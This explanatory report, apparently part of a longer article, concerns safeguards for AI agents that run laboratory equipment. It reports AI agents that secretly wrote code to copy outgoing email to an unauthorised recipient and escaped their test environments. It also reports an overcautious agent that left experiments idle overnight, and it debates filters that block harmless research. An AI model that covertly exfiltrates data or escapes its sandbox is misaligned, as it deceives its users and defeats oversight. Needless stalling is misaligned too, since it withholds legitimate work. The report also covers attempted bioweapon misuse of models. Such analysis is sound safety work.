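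OpenAI disclosed in November that one of its agents lost its earlier context and then wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions but isn't sure. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and California has sued it over what the state describes as 80 loss-of-control incidents.

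These numbers could reflect a high rate of misbehaviour, or a low rate across a very large amount of work that OpenAI has searched unusually thoroughly. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing how many runs OpenAI reviewed and what share of unacceptable actions its monitors miss.

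## What safeguards does a laboratory directed by AI need?

The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments did their damage on computers. An agent that controls laboratory equipment could also accidentally start a fire or wreck a robot arm by choosing a wrong quantity, mixing incompatible chemicals or driving one machine into another. A person could deliberately misuse the laboratory to make a weapon or something else dangerous.

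Accidents and misuse need different safeguards. A limit on a heater's temperature can prevent a fire, but it doesn't reveal why someone wants the product. A laboratory may keep out a person with bad intentions by checking customers' identities, but it still needs another way to detect an honest chemist's mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point.

### Troubleshooting from real results

Laboratory instructions often fail at the first attempt, and a beginner who got them from a single query may not know which step went wrong. A model that is given the result can suggest a likely cause and, in a closed loop, test it. This troubleshooting helps ordinary researchers, but it could also help someone with a harmful aim.

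Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a beginner gets each one right 80% of the time. The whole procedure works 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and starting over once after a failure raises the chance of success to only 20%. If the beginner can tell whether each step worked and repeat it once if it didn't, each step fails 4% of the time and the chance of success rises to 66%.

Models have become much better at answering questions about failed experiments. Anthropic reported in 2025 that within a year Claude had gone from below expert level to well above it on a virology troubleshooting test. Anthropic added that its models could not yet do science on their own at an expert level. The test required answering questions, which is easier than making an experiment work.

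### Checks between the plan and the equipment

A laboratory can place several checks between an agent's plan and the machines. The table shows how they might work in the yeast laboratory.

| Check | Example | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on operations | The robot can't heat a plate above 40 °C | A harmful combination of permitted steps |
| Validation before execution | A program rejects a volume too large for the well | A wrong value within the permitted range |
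| Simulation | The agent tries the plan on a virtual robot | Any hazard the simulator leaves out |
| Human sign-off | A biologist approves each new compound | Errors the biologist doesn't notice |
| Logs | A program records every command and reading | Any harm that happens before someone reads them |

Limits are most reliable when a separate program enforces them, because agents sometimes break rules they have read. A laboratory can also restrict the language the agent uses to write instructions. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024) describes CLAIRify, a 2023 system for generating robot programs in a specialised language that took account of constraints in the robot's surroundings. If such a language has no command for a forbidden operation, the agent can't request it.

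A plan can pass validation and still contain errors. In the GPT-5 protein study, for example, a plate with a thousandfold unit error passed the schema check. AutoLabs, a system that writes instructions for a liquid-handling robot, goes further by using software for its calculations and correcting its own work. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) regards this as part of a shift in the field's focus from whether a model can operate a robot to whether the whole system can catch errors before an experiment. Even so, some faulty AutoLabs instructions got past both its own checks and a human expert.

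A second check helps less when it misses the same errors as the first. If a program and a person each catch 90% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. But if neither can detect a particular 5% of errors, and their other misses are independent, about 5.3% get past both, even though each still catches 90% overall.

Simulation lets a team test an agent in the same hazardous situation many times without endangering anyone. *ChemWorld* (2026), which provides simulated chemistry for controlled and repeatable tests of agents, notes that samples, instrument access and waiting times limit how often a physical laboratory can repeat an experiment under matched conditions. But a simulator includes only the hazards its designers thought of, so a laboratory should still make its first physical runs with small amounts of harmless materials.

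Logs help people reconstruct an accident and may also reveal misuse that no single request would show. The laboratory should store them where the agent can't edit them.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard builds safety limits into the software that connects agents to machines. Anthropic started work on it with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biology research centre in Virginia, and opened an early version to selected laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026.

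Each machine has a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "read temperature" and "set temperature" into instructions the machine can follow. According to Anthropic, users describe the machine in ordinary language, including facts its code may not contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the machine can measure, what the agent can adjust and which limits the driver will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives limits on a robot arm's speed and angles as examples.

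#### The Carnegie Mellon demonstration

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the standard with a liquid-handling robot, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a technical review of the early projects, reports that the researchers deliberately created six faults, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any machine moved. This is the right kind of test, but a system that stops only 80% of faults would still stop all six about 26% of the time. The researchers also chose the faults in advance, while real accidents often involve faults nobody expected.

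TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio* says the agent was based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent next measured how an effect changed with the dose of a substance. In the first run, the doses were too high and the readings levelled off, so the fitted curve matched the data poorly. Without human intervention, the agent judged the result inadequate, discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration and ran a second experiment, which met the required standard.

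This is a clear example of an agent correcting an experiment, although a short program could follow the same rule. Repeating the work was reasonable because a mistake would waste only another plate. If the agent had been using a scarce sample or a hazardous material, a person should have decided whether to repeat it.

#### Too little caution and too much

At Genentech, every action Claude took was permitted, but some made a problem worse. Bubbles in a protein solution were causing errors, and Claude kept retrying in the same well, which produced more bubbles. According to noze, Claude handled the problem properly for the rest of the run after staff told it to move to a clean well and mix less. A limit on speed or volume might not have prevented the repeated retries, because Claude had misunderstood the cause of the errors.

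QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, had the opposite problem. Its agent often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions that were only slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. The team still concluded that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough".

QuEra's project also suggests a way to use an agent's work without leaving the agent in control. Claude spent a night improving a script that restores a laser to the right frequency after a disturbance. In a later test, with no agent involved, the script succeeded 695 of 700 times. People can inspect such a script before using it, and it will only follow its written instructions. However, it may not handle a fault that didn't occur during development.

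At the end of August, noze found that Anthropic had not yet published the standard's text, a written security model or a way to test whether a device complies. Anthropic plans to make the standard open source and publish its findings from the trial period as guidance. It is also developing a plan to reduce the risk of misuse in the physical world.

### Do models recognise laboratory hazards?

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well 19 models recognise laboratory hazards, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios. For each scenario, a model had to identify hazards and predict the consequences of particular actions.

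| Test | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions without images | GPT-4o | 86.55% |
| Predicting consequences | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.85% |
| Identifying hazards | GPT-4o-mini | 67.85% |

The models did best on common hazards, averaging 70%. They averaged 53% on improper operation of equipment and 56% on the incidents most likely to happen, which are serious weaknesses for an agent that operates equipment. They also tended to emphasise a few dramatic dangers and overlook others.

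GPT-4o-mini led at identifying hazards partly because it wrote longer lists. When Zhou and colleagues required every model to name the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o did better. A researcher who has to read dozens of warnings about unlikely hazards could miss the right one.

The usual remedies didn't reliably help. Giving a model reference documents often lowered its score, and ChemCrow's chemistry tools helped inconsistently, but extra training substantially improved the smaller models.

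All 19 models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores can't show how well the leading models of late 2026 recognise hazards. The later models may be much better, but newer models in the study did not consistently beat older ones on the scenarios. A laboratory should test the model it plans to use, preferably on its own equipment and materials. It would still need enforced limits even if the model scored perfectly, because an agent can know about a hazard and still make a mistake.

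### Do models help novices?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that normally block dangerous requests.

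Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the data are consistent with models making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. On the cell-culture task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis added later, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

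Participants' records show that the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often supplied incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for another, which limited how much they helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The result doesn't show how much help a model could give now. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer of those mistakes. Participants also had to learn manual skills that a robot could supply in an automated laboratory. However, an outside laboratory that runs the experiments can inspect each order and refuse it, a check that a person working alone can avoid.

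The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who already have the manual skills. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the company described five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026, including a request for help with a grant application.

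Anthropic couldn't establish whether these scientists meant any harm. Much biology is dual-use, meaning the same work could help make a vaccine or a weapon. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* explains that the company acted because the users combined sensitive research with efforts to hide its purpose and their location. It also notes that someone could split a dangerous project into dozens of requests that each look innocent.

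### Rules for laboratories and access to models

Biosafety levels match a laboratory's precautions to the organisms it handles. You On AI Field Guide's *Biosafety Levels* describes level 1 as suitable for organisms that don't make healthy adults ill. Level 2 adds protective clothing and safety cabinets. Level 3 adds controlled access and special ventilation for organisms that can cause serious disease when inhaled. Level 4 is for the most dangerous organisms. The same precautions should apply whether a person or an agent chooses the experiment, so an agent in a level 1 laboratory shouldn't be able to order anything that needs a higher level.

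Cloud laboratories run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. They can verify each customer's identity and workplace, and check orders for dangerous materials, organisms and DNA sequences. If an AI agent places the order, the laboratory still needs to know which person is responsible for the order. Since someone could split a project among several laboratories, they may also need to compare records.

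The US government has promoted both automation and screening. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended investing in automated cloud laboratories. It also recommended that institutions with federal research funding use only DNA suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, includes a review of federal robotic laboratories that could run AI-directed experiments. Gounder (2026), a physician who analyzed the five cases in *Anthropic report*, argues that US rules on DNA screening and risky research still have gaps.

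From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will cover safety functions that rely on AI. The Next Web reports that such functions will need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU rules. This should help prevent accidents, but the regulation exempts machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, and it isn't designed to detect misuse.

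Vetted access gives approved researchers capabilities that a developer withholds from the public. Anthropic has set up such a programme for biology with the US government, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives trusted organisations models with looser safety restrictions, Inc. Russia reports. Vetting can reduce the burden on legitimate researchers, but the scientists in Anthropic's five cases show why an institution's name isn't enough to approve someone. One of them was affiliated with a military research institute, Leong reports.

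Anthropic also has a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* cites an unnamed source who says the company wants Claude to direct robots there with limited human intervention. A spokesperson said that human oversight and involvement are essential for safety. Anthropic has ruled out clinical trials for now, though partly to avoid competing with drug companies. Neither statement specifies which experiments need approval, and the Reuters article doesn't give the laboratory's biosafety level.

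### How strict should the safeguards be?

One argument for setting up safeguards before giving an agent autonomy is that software can't undo physical damage. As noze points out, isolating an agent's software doesn't help once a robot arm has hit a microscope or ruined hours of sample preparation. Someone could also get hurt if a laboratory waits for accidents to reveal which limits are missing.

Another argument about misuse is that current protections depend heavily on each developer's choices. Gounder stresses that Anthropic blocked the five cases voluntarily, so another company could have provided the help. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and work with outside evaluators. It also proposes public investment to make biological attacks harder to carry out.

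Strict safeguards can also obstruct ordinary research. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would at first block some harmless requests. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* argues that if every new model launched with restrictions like Fable 5's, they would block undergraduate coursework and questions about personal health. It also warns that excessive caution could slow the development of new treatments.

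The loss from wrongly blocked research could be substantial. According to Inc. Russia, the biotechnology company BigHat Biosciences connected Claude to its laboratory's data, and the laboratory made and tested about 1,010 antibody variants in ten weeks. Some bound to their target more than ten times as strongly as the originals. A filter that stopped this project because it resembled dangerous work would have delayed useful research and prevented no harm. Anthropic says it has since reduced false alarms, but the 60% reduction it published is for cybersecurity, not biology.

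Equipment limits, tamper-proof logs and emergency-stop tests take time to set up but rarely prevent legitimate work, so laboratories have good reason to put them in place before giving an agent more freedom. Much of the disagreement concerns filters on what researchers can ask an agent. The evidence for blocking broad areas of biology is weaker, since nobody has measured how much harm this prevents or how much research it delays.

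A laboratory can also apply stricter safeguards to some materials than to others. The yeast laboratory could let its agent choose freely from a fixed list of harmless compounds and require approval for anything else, much as people decided which new reagents GPT-5 could use in the protein project.
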